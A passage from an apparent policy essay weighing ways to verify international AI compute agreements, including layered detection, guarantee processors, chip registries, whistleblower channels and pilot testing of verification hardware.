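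Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each detect half of all violations, together they detect 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). But a violator will look for the least protected route. Suppose the verifier detects 90% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of hidden clusters. Raising detection at declared sites to 99% would achieve almost nothing, because a careful violator would already be using a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues make the same point about the weakest part of a system. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might help find hidden clusters, which more taps and sensors at declared sites would not do.

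Ansari takes a position between the others, proposing that governments use chips' existing counters for domestic rules, where companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. This is sensible for domestic regulation, but a treaty would have no way to check what today's chips are doing until the new processors are ready.

Cankaya's approach seems the strongest for an agreement that starts in the next few years, because nearly all the chips in use would lack built-in verification features. Work on new chips should still proceed without delay, because any chips sold without these features in the meantime would need outside equipment too.

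### What to start under all three views

Several pieces of work would be useful whichever approach turns out to be right.

- Chip makers and governments can preserve sales records, prepare the census and start tracking new chips. Aarne and Petrie think a system could do without a registry only if its devices were perfectly tamper-proof and able to block every violation, and if chips without them posed no danger. They consider this very unlikely at first.
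- Governments can set up protected channels for whistleblowers. These could reveal hidden chips as well as tampering with taps or guarantee processors.
- A company can run a trial of outside monitoring on one inference pod. A guarantee processor would have to interpret much of the same traffic, so the software would be useful for built-in features too.
- Governments can build a small computing cluster that both sides are able to secure. Cankaya needs one for replaying work, and Harack and colleagues and Baker and colleagues propose similar facilities.
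- Engineers can develop enclosures that show signs of tampering. The same techniques could protect taps, sensors and guarantee processors.

Scher and Thiergart note that many of these methods also suit domestic regulation, so the work would still be useful if treaty talks failed. The United States and China could do some of it together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by researchers from both countries and elsewhere, discusses how to develop verification methods that both governments could trust. If engineers from both sides test a device from the beginning, neither government has to accept a finished design from its rival.

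Orders for millions of devices should wait until the devices have gone through pilot projects and then attacks by the best available outside teams, as Baker and colleagues recommend. A flaw found in a trial affects one pod, but finding it after installation could mean replacing equipment in every large data centre.
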